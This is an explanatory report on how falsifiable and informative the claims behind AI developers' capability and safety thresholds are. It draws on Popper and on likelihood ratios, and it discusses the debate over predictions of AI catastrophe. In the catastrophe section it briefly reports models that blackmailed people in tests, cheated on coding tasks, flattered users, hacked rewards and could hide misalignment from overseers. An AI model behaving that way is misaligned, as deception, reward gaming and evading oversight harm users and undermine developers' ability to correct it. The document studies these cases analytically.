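# Falsifiability and informativeness of predictions about AI capability and safety thresholds

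## What capability thresholds are and what makes a claim falsifiable

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability in an artificial intelligence (AI) model at which a developer or regulator says that further action is necessary, such as stronger protection against theft or a delay in release. AI companies have published thresholds since 2023, mostly for abilities that could contribute to very serious harm: helping someone make biological or chemical weapons, attacking well-defended computer systems, or automating AI research. Anyone who applies a threshold has to make claims about what a model can do and what will happen if it can. Philosophers of science and statisticians would judge these claims, like any prediction, by what would show them to be false (their falsifiability) and how much we would learn if they were true (their informativeness).

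### Models, evaluations and elicitation

An AI model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output, such as an answer or code. Developers train the model by adjusting a very large set of internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs on examples improve, rather than by writing rules for each task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "frontier AI" for particularly capable models that can perform a wide variety of tasks. OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Claude models are examples.

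Models develop some abilities during training that nobody predicted, so developers have to test for them. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Many evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that produce a score. Others are uplift studies, in which one group attempts a task with the model's help and another attempts it with, for example, only an internet connection. The difference between their results shows how much the model adds.

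Scores depend heavily on how hard the testers try. A model that fails a task at the first request may succeed with better instructions, software tools, several attempts or some extra training. Trying to get a model's best possible performance is called elicitation, and developers' evaluations are supposed to include it, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. In October 2024, after reviewing its own compliance, Anthropic acknowledged in its log of safety policy changes (Anthropic, 2026) that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques. These included best-of-N (taking several answers and keeping the best) and chain-of-thought prompting (having the model write out intermediate steps). The company thought it unlikely that it had seriously underestimated its models. Still, an evaluation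 result describes a model in a particular set-up, and a different set-up might have given a different result.

### Thresholds and the if-then form

A threshold can measure things other than ability. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body, compares several kinds. Compute thresholds use the amount of computation used in training, which is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger, since a small model may be harmful and a large one benign. Risk thresholds limit the probability and size of harm, as aviation regulators do for catastrophic failures per flight hour. They are closest to what people care about, but AI lacks the accident records and well-understood failure modes that make such estimates reliable in aviation. Capability thresholds fall between the two in how easy they are to measure and how closely they track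 danger, and the Forum found them to be the most common.

A safety threshold is a stated level of risk or safeguard strength that must hold before a developer trains a model further or releases it. For example, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, recently announced that the company had raised the safety and security standards it must meet before training its next generation of models. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that this delayed the start of training by at least six weeks.

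Developers set out their thresholds, tests and planned responses in documents called frameworks. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, counts eleven companies that have followed Anthropic. Most of these frameworks began as voluntary, but California, New York and the European Union have since started to require large developers to publish something similar.

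The early frameworks shared the rule that if a model can do X, then safeguards Y must be in place. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea in 2023, worked through an example in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. His "tripwire" capability was the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. A developer may release a model with that ability only in ways that would reliably stop a determined person from getting such advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal the weights. A developer that cannot meet these conditions should neither release nor store the model. Karnofsky added that in practice this probably means pausing development when warning signs appear, before the model reaches the tripwire.

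OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two such levels. A model with "High" capability needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It was the first model the company had placed at that level.

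The conditional form of these commitments has come under pressure. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy to separate what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from a more ambitious list of safeguards that it recommends to the whole industry. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was also revising its framework. But the conditional form still appears in new proposals. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report of 1 December, describes a proposal from OpenAI's leaders that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass a set capability limit.

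A developer breaks an if-then commitment only when a model can do X and safeguards Y are missing. As long as no model can do X, the developer keeps the commitment without doing anything. So it matters a great deal how the developer decides whether a model can do X, and whether anyone could show that decision to be wrong.

### Potential falsifiers

The philosopher Karl Popper introduced the term "falsifiable" in the 1930s to distinguish the statements of empirical science from other kinds of statement. Fifty years later, in *Realism and the Aim of Science*, Popper (1996) gave a strict definition. A statement is falsifiable if and only if some possible observation, called a potential falsifier, would contradict it, whether or not that observation ever takes place. "All swans are white" is falsifiable because it conflicts with the report that a black swan stood in front of a certain statue in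 a Vienna park between 10 and 11 o'clock on the morning of 16 May 1934. Popper notes that the report is untrue, but this doesn't matter because falsifiability concerns only the logical relation between the two statements.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives the form of a potential falsifier as "There is an X at Y," where X is a particular thing and Y is a particular place and time. For an AI model, an example might be "On 3 March, with these instructions and these tools, the model wrote a working attack on this program."

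Some claims have no potential falsifier. Popper's example is the theory that all human actions are selfish. Its defenders will find a selfish motive behind any generous act. A claim can also become unfalsifiable when its defenders redefine its terms. Suppose someone who believes all swans are white meets a black one and replies that it cannot be a swan, since swans are white by definition. No bird could now count against the belief. A developer could do the same by announcing that its model cannot carry out research on its own and then, when the model does so, deciding that the work was not really research. Popper's remedy was to ask a theory's advocates to describe at least some observations that would lead them to give it up.

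### General claims and existence claims

One black swan refutes the general claim "all swans are white", but no number of white swans can prove it, because there may always be another swan that nobody has checked. A single unicorn would prove the existence claim "unicorns exist", the example in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, but failing to find one in any particular place doesn't refute it, because there may be one somewhere else.

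One of Popper's examples is the claim that "there is a ceremony whose exact performance forces the devil to appear." A failed attempt does not refute the claim, because the performer may have left out an essential detail. Similarly, when an evaluator fails to get a dangerous answer out of a model, the model may lack the ability, or the evaluator may not have found the right prompt.

To put this more exactly, let *s* stand for a set-up, meaning a choice of instructions, tools, number of attempts and extra training.

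- "The model can do X" means that there is some *s* under which the model does X. This is an existence claim.
- "The model cannot do X" means that under every *s* the model fails to do X. This is a general claim. When X is dangerous, it is a rule-out claim.

A single successful run proves that a model can do a task and refutes the claim that it cannot. A thousand failed runs do not settle the question, although they may be good reason to believe that the model cannot do the task, depending on how well the testers chose their set-ups.

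Developers would like to establish the rule-out claim before releasing a model without extra safeguards. It is the falsifiable claim of the pair, but tests can only refute it or fail to refute it. Companies' statements reflect this difficulty. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The firmer statement that Astra had reached that level came three weeks later, after more testing. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that one of its thresholds for automated AI research was becoming hard to rule out with confidence, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than the company would like.

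Narrowing the claim removes the asymmetry between proving and refuting it. "The model fails all 200 of these tasks under these five set-ups" covers 1,000 runs, and a tester who completes them all will have either proved or refuted it. But it is a much weaker claim than "the model cannot do X", and inferring the second from the first takes further argument. Many thresholds also concern what a model can do reliably, or with a substantial chance of success, so one lucky run does not show that a model has reached them.

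### What falsifiable does not mean

A claim can be falsifiable without being false, tested or easy to test, though everyday speech often confuses these. Einstein's principle that gravitational and inertial mass are proportional has many potential falsifiers, and every experiment so far has been consistent with it. Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the atom was also falsifiable, and it turned out to be false. Popper still counted it as a scientific hypothesis, although a better one replaced it. A claim that nobody has tested can be just as falsifiable as either of these.

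The definition also doesn't require that anyone be able to make the contradicting observation. A single success would falsify "This model would fail the task even after a billion attempts", but the test might cost more than anyone would pay. What people can test also changes with time. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Copernicus's theory that the Earth goes round the Sun at first gave astronomers no prediction that could have counted against it, and they only later worked out how to test it.

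Even a test that goes against a claim does not conclusively disprove it, because someone can always blame the instruments or add an assumption that explains the result away. Popper accepted this but thought that people made too much of it. His example is an older model of the atom, in which the positive charge was spread through the atom's whole volume. Two of Ernest Rutherford's students fired alpha particles at thin gold leaf and found that about one in 20,000 bounced back. The old model did not make this impossible, but it made it so unlikely that Rutherford and others gave the model up. Most evidence about AI models will also fall short of proof, and somebody will have to decide whether it is enough.

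### A falsifiable claim that says almost nothing

If a developer predicts that its next AI model will not score exactly 37 on an exam marked in whole points from 0 to 100, the prediction is falsifiable, because a score of 37 would contradict it. The developer can state it in advance, and anyone who sees the result can check it. But the prediction is nearly worthless, because it rules out only one of 101 possible scores. If every score were equally likely, it would come true about 99% of the time, whether or not the developer knew anything about the model.

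A narrower prediction, that the model will score between 60 and 65, allows six scores and rules out the other 95, so a developer who gets it right has probably understood something. Counting outcomes is crude, and it can't compare predictions about different things, but it shows that falsifiability is only a minimum requirement. A threshold can be falsifiable and still be of little use to anyone deciding whether to release a model.

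Someone judging a published threshold therefore has to ask three questions. The first is what would contradict the claims behind it, because otherwise the developer can apply the threshold however it likes once the results are in. The second is how informative those claims are, because a developer can avoid being wrong by making only weak predictions. The third is whether anyone could run the test in time to inform the developer's decision about a particular model. Anthropic (2026) gave an example of late evidence when it explained its February 2026 rewrite. Its models were passing most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so those tests could no longer show that the risk was low, but they were not enough to show that it was high. The company had supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and such studies took so long that more powerful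 models were available by the time they finished.

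## Comparing how much two predictions say

Counting the outcomes that each forecast rules out doesn't help when the forecasts cover different things. One analyst might forecast a single developer's next score to within five points, while another forecasts only that the next models from all five leading developers will pass. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, first published in German in 1934, Popper found that logic can rank some pairs of claims by how much they rule out, but not others.

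### Popper's four laws of orbits

Popper defined the empirical content of a statement as the class of its potential falsifiers. He pictured all possible events as a circle and the events a theory forbids as a slice of it. A theory with a wider slice can be refuted by more possible observations, so it is more informative about the world. The events a theory allows are its range, so a theory with more content has a narrower range. A theory that forbade the whole circle would contradict itself, because something has to happen.

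Popper compared the content of theories by inclusion. Theory A has more content than theory B if every observation that would refute B would also refute A, and at least one other observation would refute A alone. If each theory has a potential falsifier that the other lacks, we can't rank them this way. Counting potential falsifiers wouldn't work because both theories have infinitely many. Anything a theory forbids stays forbidden when we add an unrelated detail. For example, a black swan contradicts "all swans are white" whether or not it is raining, and at any time of day.

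He illustrated this with four possible laws about the closed orbits of heavenly bodies, which he called *p*, *q*, *r* and *s*.

| | The orbits are circles | The orbits are ellipses |
|---|---|---|
| All heavenly bodies | *p* | *r* |
| Planets only | *q* | *s* |

Planets are heavenly bodies, and a circle is a special kind of ellipse, so each law implies the law below it and the law to its right. *p* implies all the others, and *s* follows from any of them. Moving down the table reduces a law's content by reducing its generality (Popper's word was "universality"), which is how many cases it covers. Moving right reduces content by reducing precision, which is how narrow a range of outcomes the law allows for each case.

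That leaves *q*, "all orbits of planets are circles", and *r*, "all orbits of heavenly bodies are ellipses". *q* is more precise, and *r* is more general. A planet moving in a slightly flattened ellipse would falsify *q* but not *r*, while a comet on an egg-shaped orbit would falsify *r* but not *q*. Neither law has more content in Popper's sense, because each can be falsified by an observation that is consistent with the other.

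The rule is easier to apply when every claim has the form "if something is an A, then it is a B," such as "if something is the orbit of a planet, then it is an ellipse." Widening A makes the claim more general, and narrowing B makes it more precise. "If A then B" implies "if C then D" whenever every C is an A and every B is a D.

Forecasts about AI fit the same form, as in "if this developer releases a model next year, the model will score above 50 on this test." The forecaster can make this more general by covering five developers, or more precise by replacing "above 50" with "70 to 74". Making both changes adds content. Adding a condition to the if-part removes content, even though the longer sentence looks more exact. "If this developer releases a model next year and tests it without internet access, the model will score above 50" covers fewer cases, so a score of 50 or below on a test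 with internet access no longer counts against it.

Precision in a prediction is useful only as far as someone can measure it. Popper pointed out that if two theories differ by less than the instruments can detect, no experiment can decide between them until the instruments improve. Physicists therefore publish a margin of error with each measurement. Popper's example was Robert Millikan's value for the charge of the electron, 4.774 ± 0.005, in units of 10⁻¹⁰. If a model's score varies by two points either way when testers repeat an exam, a forecast of exactly 72 is hardly more testable than a forecast of 70 to 74.

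Popper recommended preferring theories with the most content because they are the easiest to refute. But he noted that whenever two statements can be ranked by logic, the one with more content is less probable, since there are fewer ways for it to be right.

### Measuring content in bits

That link with probability gives a way to put numbers on content, including for claims like *q* and *r* that logic can't rank. Let P(*c*) be the probability that someone gives to a claim *c* before seeing the result, known as the prior probability. The content of the claim in bits, the standard unit of information, is then

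content(*c*) = −log₂ P(*c*)

A claim that was certain to come true carries 0 bits, and each halving of the prior probability adds 1 bit, so a claim with a probability of one half carries 1 bit and a claim with a probability of one quarter carries 2. This measure never contradicts Popper's ranking, because a claim can't be more probable than something it implies. Because the measure is logarithmic, two independent claims asserted together carry the sum of their bits.

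Suppose a test has 100 tasks worth one point each, and that all 101 possible scores, from 0 to 100, are equally likely beforehand.

| Prediction | Scores it allows | Prior probability | Content in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 to 74 | 5 | 5/101 | 4.34 |
| Above 50 | 50 | 50/101 | 1.01 |
| Not exactly 37 | 100 | 100/101 | 0.01 |

A forecaster would need about 300 predictions like "not exactly 37" to say as much as "70 to 74" does.

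Suppose an analyst predicts that the next models from five developers will all score above 50. If the five results are independent, the prior probability is (50/101)⁵, or about 3%, and the claim carries 5.07 bits. That is more than the 4.34 bits in "70 to 74" for one developer. But if the five models always get the same score, the other four results add nothing, and the claim carries only 1.01 bits. So a vague claim about many models can carry more information than a precise claim about one, or much less, depending on how closely the models' scores track each other.

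Even a slight similarity among the models can reverse the order. If the analyst allows a 5% chance that all five models will get the same score, and otherwise treats them as independent, the general claim drops to 4.24 bits, just below the precise one. At a 50% chance, it drops to 1.93 bits. Developers train on much of the same text and copy one another's methods, so a forecast about "all frontier models" is usually closer to one prediction than to five.

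### What the number depends on

Few people who know the subject would think all 101 scores equally likely. Suppose the developer's last model scored 68 and scores have been rising by a few points at a time. An informed analyst might then assign a 40% probability to "70 to 74" and 98% to "above 50". The first claim now carries 1.32 bits and the second only 0.03. A developer could still present "above 50" as a successful prediction, although this analyst would have learned almost nothing from it.

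The result also depends on how we divide up the outcomes. If the testers publish only three grades (below 70, 70 to 74, and 75 or more) and we treat the grades as equally likely, "70 to 74" carries 1.58 bits instead of 4.34. With a continuous quantity, the choice of scale can change which claim carries more information. Suppose the longest task that a model can finish would take a person between 1 and 128 hours. If every hour is equally likely, "8 to 16 hours" carries 3.99 bits and "64 to 128 hours" carries 0.99. If every doubling is equally likely, each claim covers one of the seven doublings and carries 2.81 bits.

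In a later note to his book, Popper argued that any attempt to put all statements on one scale must contain something arbitrary that logic doesn't supply. His example was the claim that all adult men are more than two feet high, whose content depends on how one chooses to measure the space of possible heights. The practical answer is to state the prior and the list of outcomes along with the number of bits, so that people who disagree about a forecast's content can at least see whether they disagree about AI or about the scale.

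A prediction can also be improbable without being more informative. The informed analyst might give "5 to 9" a probability of one in a thousand, which gives it 9.97 bits, far more than "70 to 74", even though both predictions allow exactly five scores. Vignero and Wenmackers (2021), in *Degrees of riskiness, falsifiability, and truthlikeness*, separate two reasons why a prediction may be improbable. It may be informative, meaning that it picks out a small part of what could happen, or a particular person may think it unlikely given what they already know. They argue that only informativeness helps science to advance, and that choosing a hypothesis simply because it seems unlikely would be irrational.

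It therefore makes sense to keep two figures for a forecast. Bits calculated by treating all outcomes as equally likely measure how much the forecast rules out, and bits calculated from an informed prior measure how surprising its success would be. "5 to 9" and "70 to 74" have the same first figure but different second figures. A high second figure is a reason to be impressed only after the forecast has come true.

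### Three market pundits

Vignero and Wenmackers begin with an example adapted from a 1990 article by Jefferys. Three pundits forecast a stock market index a year ahead. A bold pundit names a value and gives a standard deviation (a measure of the likely error) of 2%. A cautious pundit names the same value with a standard deviation of 20%. The third says only that the market will fluctuate. If the index ends up close to the named value, all three would be right, but we would want to hear more from the bold pundit, would be less interested in the cautious one, and would have no interest in the third.

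A strict test of falsifiability doesn't give this ranking. If the bold and cautious forecasts are bell curves, they give every value of the index some probability, so no result strictly contradicts either of them. The least useful forecast, "The market will fluctuate", would then be the only falsifiable one of the three, because the index could stay perfectly flat. The opposite forecast, that the index will not move at all, is equally falsifiable but extremely risky.

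In another version of the example, each of the two pundits who named a value gives a range and treats every value inside it as equally likely. The bold pundit's range is ten times narrower than the cautious pundit's, so it carries 3.32 more bits of information if the possible values are evenly spread. Suppose the index lands just outside the narrow range and well inside the wide one. The bold forecast is false, and if these were the only two candidates, the cautious one would now be certain. But Vignero and Wenmackers think it reasonable to look more closely at the bold pundit's method, because its forecast was so close despite the narrow range. Someone who records only hits and misses would overlook the near miss and would reward forecasters for giving wide ranges.

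They also sort theories into four classes by how much freedom each leaves to events, using a scheme from earlier work by Thyssen and Wenmackers. The examples here apply the scheme to a model's next test score.

| Class | What the theory specifies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I | A single outcome | "It will score 72." |
| II | Every possible outcome, with a probability for each | "Each score from 70 to 74 has a 15% chance, and the other 96 scores share the rest equally." |
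| III | Every possible outcome, but not a probability for each | "It will score above 50." |
| IV | Only some of the possible outcomes | "It may do something that the test cannot score." |

General laws such as "all swans are white" fall into Class III, as does the forecast that the market will fluctuate. Most claims about capability thresholds belong there too, because they are claims that a model can or cannot do something, with no probability assigned to each possible result. Class IV includes the least informative claim, that anything can happen.

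Predictions in earlier classes are usually more informative than those in later ones, but there are exceptions. "All 101 scores are equally likely" is a Class II claim that rules out nothing, whereas "70 to 74" is a Class III claim that rules out 96 scores. A forecast with probabilities can still be uninformative if the forecaster spreads them over too many outcomes.

Vignero and Wenmackers recommend testing Class I theories first, because if these theories are wrong, scientists will find out soonest. They recognise that this might seem to conflict with modesty about the unknown, and suggest expressing that modesty in a comment on the theory rather than in the theory itself. A developer following this advice would forecast a score of 70 to 74 and say separately how confident it is in its forecasting method. If it instead forecast "70 to 74, unless the model develops in unexpected ways", no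 score could show the forecast to be wrong.

### What a test shows about rival claims

Even a precise prediction that comes true may provide little support for the theory behind it. Suppose a developer predicts that its next model will score 70 to 74 on a mathematics test because it has become better at mathematics. A critic predicts the same range, but because the test questions have leaked into the training data and the model has memorised many of the answers. The model scores 72. Both predictions carried 4.34 bits of information and both were right, but the score doesn't show which explanation is correct. Testing the model on new questions would help distinguish them, because the critic would expect a much lower score.

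Statisticians express this with the likelihood ratio. For evidence *E* and two rival claims *H* and *R*, the ratio is

P(*E* given *H*) / P(*E* given *R*)

The odds on *H* against *R* after the test equal the odds before it multiplied by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, even if the evidence is remarkable in itself. The developer's and critic's forecasts have a ratio of 1 for every score between 70 and 74.

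A precise prediction that turns out right gains support over a vaguer rival because more scores would have refuted it. Suppose *H* is "70 to 74", *R* is "above 50", and each treats the scores it allows as equally likely. A score of 72 has a probability of 1/5 under *H* and 1/50 under *R*, so it favours *H* by a ratio of 10 to 1. A score of 60 would refute *H* but not *R*.

The ratio also depends on which tests are possible. Vignero and Wenmackers describe a bag of three marbles, which holds either two black and one white or two white and one black. The tester may draw only one marble at a time and must put it back before drawing again. The probability of drawing black is 2/3 if the bag holds two black marbles and 1/3 if it holds one, so each black draw doubles the odds on two and each white draw halves them. After seven black draws and three white, the odds have risen sixteenfold. No number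 of draws will make either claim about the bag certain, a difficulty with claims about chance that Popper treated separately. But a tester who may empty the bag can decide between the same two claims with certainty.

### Are predictions of AI catastrophe unfalsifiable?

These distinctions matter in a long-running argument about whether AI will kill everyone. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AI systems trained with methods like today's will end up with preferences very different from ours, and that once such systems are more powerful than humans, they will kill us all as a side effect of pursuing what they want. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object that this theory makes no testable predictions about the systems that exist before then, which leaves it "functionally unfalsifiable".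 The three run Mechanize, a company that builds technology for automating work. Some critics accuse the company of helping to bring the catastrophe about.

Barnett and colleagues want the theory to make predictions about AI systems that people can study now. They agree that it would be unreasonable to demand evidence from an existing hostile superintelligence. Millions of people use current systems every day in situations that never came up in training, and they rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that this is weak evidence, because companies train models to seem friendly and many different goals could lead a model to play that role. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could say the same about anybody. A coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but we rightly dismiss the idea without specific evidence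 of a plot.

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that friendly behaviour is about equally probable whether or not a model's underlying goals are friendly, which gives a likelihood ratio near 1. The cookie example doesn't refute this, because cookies are also about equally probable from a generous colleague and from a competent poisoner. We dismiss the poisoner because the prior is low. We know from long experience that poisoners are rare, but nobody has comparable experience of AI systems more powerful than humans. Barnett and colleagues put more weight on how people have made other technologies safer over successive versions, while Yudkowsky and Soares think that record is a poor guide to something that could defeat us. Most of the disagreement is about which past cases to learn from, and calling the theory unfalsifiable doesn't settle that.

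Both sides do cite some evidence from current models. Yudkowsky and Soares list cases in which models blackmailed people in tests, cheated on coding tasks, flattered users or encouraged their delusions. They say one would expect this if AI systems had "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues answer that people also blackmail, cheat and flatter, so the cases fit "human drives" better. The LessWrong author S.K. replies by citing stranger behaviour, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o developing a persona obsessed with spirals and having users post messages about it online.

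In this part of the argument, the "human drives" theory rules out very little, because people have done so many terrible and peculiar things, and the "alien drives" theory rules out even less. Both sides also sorted the cases after they had happened. To get a likelihood ratio, they would have had to say beforehand how probable each theory made blackmail or an obsession with spirals. S.K. adds that human drives wouldn't be reassuring anyway, because ordinary people have taken part in genocide.

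Barnett and colleagues also make two charges that are hard to reconcile. They say that the theory would most naturally predict that we'd catch models plotting, which we don't, and that the listed cases favour the opposite theory. If so, the theory has consequences for present systems, and the evidence counts against it. But they also say that the theory is compatible with anything. Both charges could be true only if the theory was testable at first and became untestable as its defenders explained away the evidence, which is roughly the history they describe. They point out that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee language models, or that models with today's abilities would be so easy to make friendly, and then maintained that their theory had been compatible with these developments all along.

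Duncan Sabien, who endorses the book, says that the theory's predictions about how current models would go wrong are coming true, including deception, hacking and "brittle proxies" (stand-in goals that stop matching what the developer wanted). These are real predictions about present systems, but they don't favour the theory over every rival. Researchers had been reporting similar failures for decades. In a 1998 simulation, an AI program received rewards for cycling towards a goal and no penalty for cycling away, so it rode in circles. Barnett and colleagues also expect models to flatter users and to exploit mistakes in how developers reward them. These behaviours are evidence against the view that AI would simply do as it was told, but they don't show whether Barnett or Yudkowsky is right about extinction.

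### Whether falsifiability is symmetric

Matthew Barnett made the same complaint eighteen months earlier, in a comment on the communications strategy of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), where Yudkowsky and Soares work. Several people there seemed to put the chance of catastrophe this century above 80% unless the world paused AI development, while Barnett put it below 20%. He argued that anyone with a model good enough to justify such confidence should be able to use it to predict something new before the catastrophe.

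Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for his forecasts of AI progress, replied that falsifiability is a relation between two theories. He said that calling a theory unfalsifiable is shorthand for saying that it makes the same predictions as some rival, which means the rival is unfalsifiable too. If doom and no-doom theories make the same predictions about everything until it is too late to act, neither side can use that against the other. Kokotajlo thought this was unfortunate for humanity but no reason to think the doom theories were false.

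Martin Randall disagreed, using the claims "Jesus will come again" and "Jesus will not come again" as an example. If Jesus comes tomorrow, the second claim is false, but a day without a return doesn't make either claim false, however many such days pass. So the second claim is falsifiable and the first is not, at least within any fixed period. Kokotajlo answered that someone who believes the first claim must assign at least a small probability to a return tomorrow, so each day without one is slight evidence against the claim, and enough such days effectively falsify it.

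Randall is right about falsifiability as Popper defined it, which concerns a single claim and the observations that would contradict it. His two claims are an existence claim and its denial, like "the model can do X" and "the model cannot do X". Kokotajlo is right about likelihood ratios. Evidence that favours one claim over another by ten to one counts against the other by the same factor. But some possible observations can shift the odds much further than others. A return would refute the denial at once. If believers gave it a 1% chance each year, a century without one would only reduce the odds on their claim to about 37% of what they were. If they didn't say when it might happen, the likelihood ratio would have no definite value, and the century would not count against their claim.

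Randall also argued that a theory is less risky if it allows everything its rivals allow and more. A blue sky would refute a theory that the sky must be green, but no colour could refute a theory that it may be green or not green. This is Popper's comparison of ranges again, and it is the fairest form of the complaint against MIRI. Two theories may both fit everything that has happened so far even though one was much riskier than the other.

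In the comments on *OpenAI could help X-risk by wagering itself*, a 2023 LessWrong post, a commenter who writes as 1a3orn asked people worried about AI to make surprising predictions about something other than everyone's death. Someone who foresaw an asteroid strike, 1a3orn pointed out, could say beforehand where in the sky to look for the asteroid. A commenter who appears to be Kokotajlo replied by comparing the worriers to people who warn that a fire in a room will grow until it kills the dog inside. Those people have made plenty of successful predictions compared with anyone who said that the fire would go out, but none compared with someone who agreed that it would grow and thought that the dog would somehow survive.

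The reply listed predictions from about a decade earlier: that human-level AI would arrive within our lifetimes, that it would act as an agent and not just a tool, and that companies and nations would race to build it at the expense of safety. Many people rejected these ideas when they were new. Another commenter pointed out that Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil had made several of the same predictions in the 1990s, and 1a3orn added that MIRI's early writing had wrongly expected clever algorithms to matter more than computing power. Kokotajlo's side can fairly object that the opposition has changed. People who used to say that advanced AI was not coming now say that it is coming but won't kill us, and complain that the two sides no longer disagree about anything testable. Still, correctly predicting that AI would become powerful is only weak support for a view about what powerful AI will do.

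### Endpoints and the road to them

Yudkowsky's own answer, as Barnett reports it, is that endpoints are easier to predict than the steps in between. Sometimes they are. An atom with a half-life of one minute may decay in the next second or last for several minutes, but the chance that it survives for an hour is about one in a quintillion. A human player can predict that a strong chess program will win without being able to predict its moves. Barnett considered a similar example, a chemical reaction whose final state is easier to predict than its intermediate stages, and replied that chemists have strong evidence for expecting that final state. Physicists likewise learned the atom's half-life by watching many atoms decay, and chess programs have already won many games. These endpoints are predictable because people have watched similar processes finish many times, which no one has done with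 superintelligent AI.

Other commenters offered a comparison that doesn't depend on repetition. Leonardo da Vinci expected that people would one day fly, because birds could, long before anyone knew how to build an aircraft. Barnett accepted that this kind of argument can show that superintelligence is possible and could be dangerous, but he denied that it supports a probability above 80%. This seems right, since "people will fly one day" has far less content than "people will fly within a century, and most of the passengers will die."

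Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that evidence can raise people's confidence in a theory only if different evidence would have lowered it. If events have made MIRI's researchers more certain, they should be able to say what would have made them less certain. Someone can also become more confident through reasoning alone, as a mathematician does after finding a proof. Some arguments for catastrophe rely on such reasoning, and they concern abilities that no present system has. Critics of these arguments have to find the faulty step, because a lack of observations can't show where it is.

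How confident people need to be in a prediction before acting on it is a separate question. S.K. points out that building a superintelligence would be a bad idea even if it had only a 20% chance of committing genocide and an 80% chance of creating a utopia. Barnett puts the risk below 20% and still opposes a shutdown, because he thinks that AI could greatly reduce deaths from other causes and that a pause would barely lower the risk. A danger can be worth guarding against even if the theory that predicts it isn't falsifiable, but people who want others to make sacrifices to prevent it need to give reasons for the probability they assign to it.

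The rivals do disagree about something that may happen before a catastrophe. Barnett and colleagues expect a long period in which AI systems can resist human control in some circumstances but not others, and developers find and correct problems. Yudkowsky and Soares think that methods that worked on weaker systems will have to work the first time on a system strong enough to kill us. S.K. cites *AI 2027*, a scenario Kokotajlo co-wrote, in which a company improves its models step by step but fails to notice that one has become misaligned, because the model no longer reasons in text that people can read. So the two sides should make different predictions about whether a correction made to one generation of models still works in the next, more capable one. Repeated success would count for Barnett's side if testers could tell a real success from a model hiding its failures. Where they can't,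 the likelihood ratio goes back to 1.

*OpenAI could help X-risk by wagering itself* had proposed a public bet of roughly this kind. OpenAI would make a claim about its ability to control its models, worded so that it could not deny a failure. The claim would have to be testable, bear strongly on whether the world needs extreme precautions, attract public attention if it failed, and be something a company would agree to say. The author left open whether any claim could meet all four conditions, and did not expect a company to make such a bet, because the company would have nothing to gain. The safety thresholds that companies now publish could serve the same purpose if their wording makes clear what would count as a failure.

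## Finding the predictions inside a developer's threshold

Anyone who wants to hold a company to a prediction must first find a sentence in its framework that could turn out to be false. This is difficult because developers explain terms, report test results, make predictions and describe their plans in the same confident tone, and a single threshold usually involves several of these kinds of statement.

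### Five kinds of statement

| Kind | Example | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | "Critical capability means the ability to do X." | It can be vague or badly chosen, but not false. |
| Measurement claim | "This model is below the line." | The model is above the line. |
| Risk claim | "Below the line, serious harm is unlikely," or "These safeguards are enough." | Serious harm is likelier than claimed. |
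| Forecast | "A model will cross the line by June." | June ends without a crossing. |
| Promise | "We will publish a report every six months." | The company doesn't publish one. |

OpenAI's announcement about Astra contains both a definition and a measurement claim. OpenAI defines a model with Critical cybersecurity capability as one that can, "with the right tools and access", find new security holes in a wide range of well-defended systems and turn them into working attacks without step-by-step human direction. People can disagree with where OpenAI drew the line, but they can't refute a definition. The measurement claim is that Astra meets this definition, which could be false. Because the definition only requires that Astra succeed with the right tools and access, this is also an existence claim, so one good demonstration would prove it.

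A developer can be right about the measurement and still be wrong about the risk. A model below the threshold might help with an attack that nobody considered when setting it. The risk might also be low for a model above the threshold if the safeguards work.

Breaking a promise is wrong, but the promise itself is not a claim that can be true or false. A company's promise often comes with a forecast that the company will keep it. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* contains an example. In February 2026 the company set a goal of finding jailbreaks (ways round a model's restrictions) at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for finding them. The target date was 1 January 2027, and Anthropic included a forecast by stating "moderate confidence" that it would succeed. Anthropic reported that it had reached the goal on 6 October 2026, after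 comparing its automated system with the bounties it ran between April and September.

This forecast had a subject, a comparison, a date and a rough probability, which is more than most statements in these documents have. Its weak point was how it would be settled. Anthropic would judge, in its own report, whether its findings were "more substantial in aggregate" than the outsiders', and two fair-minded people could disagree about that comparison.

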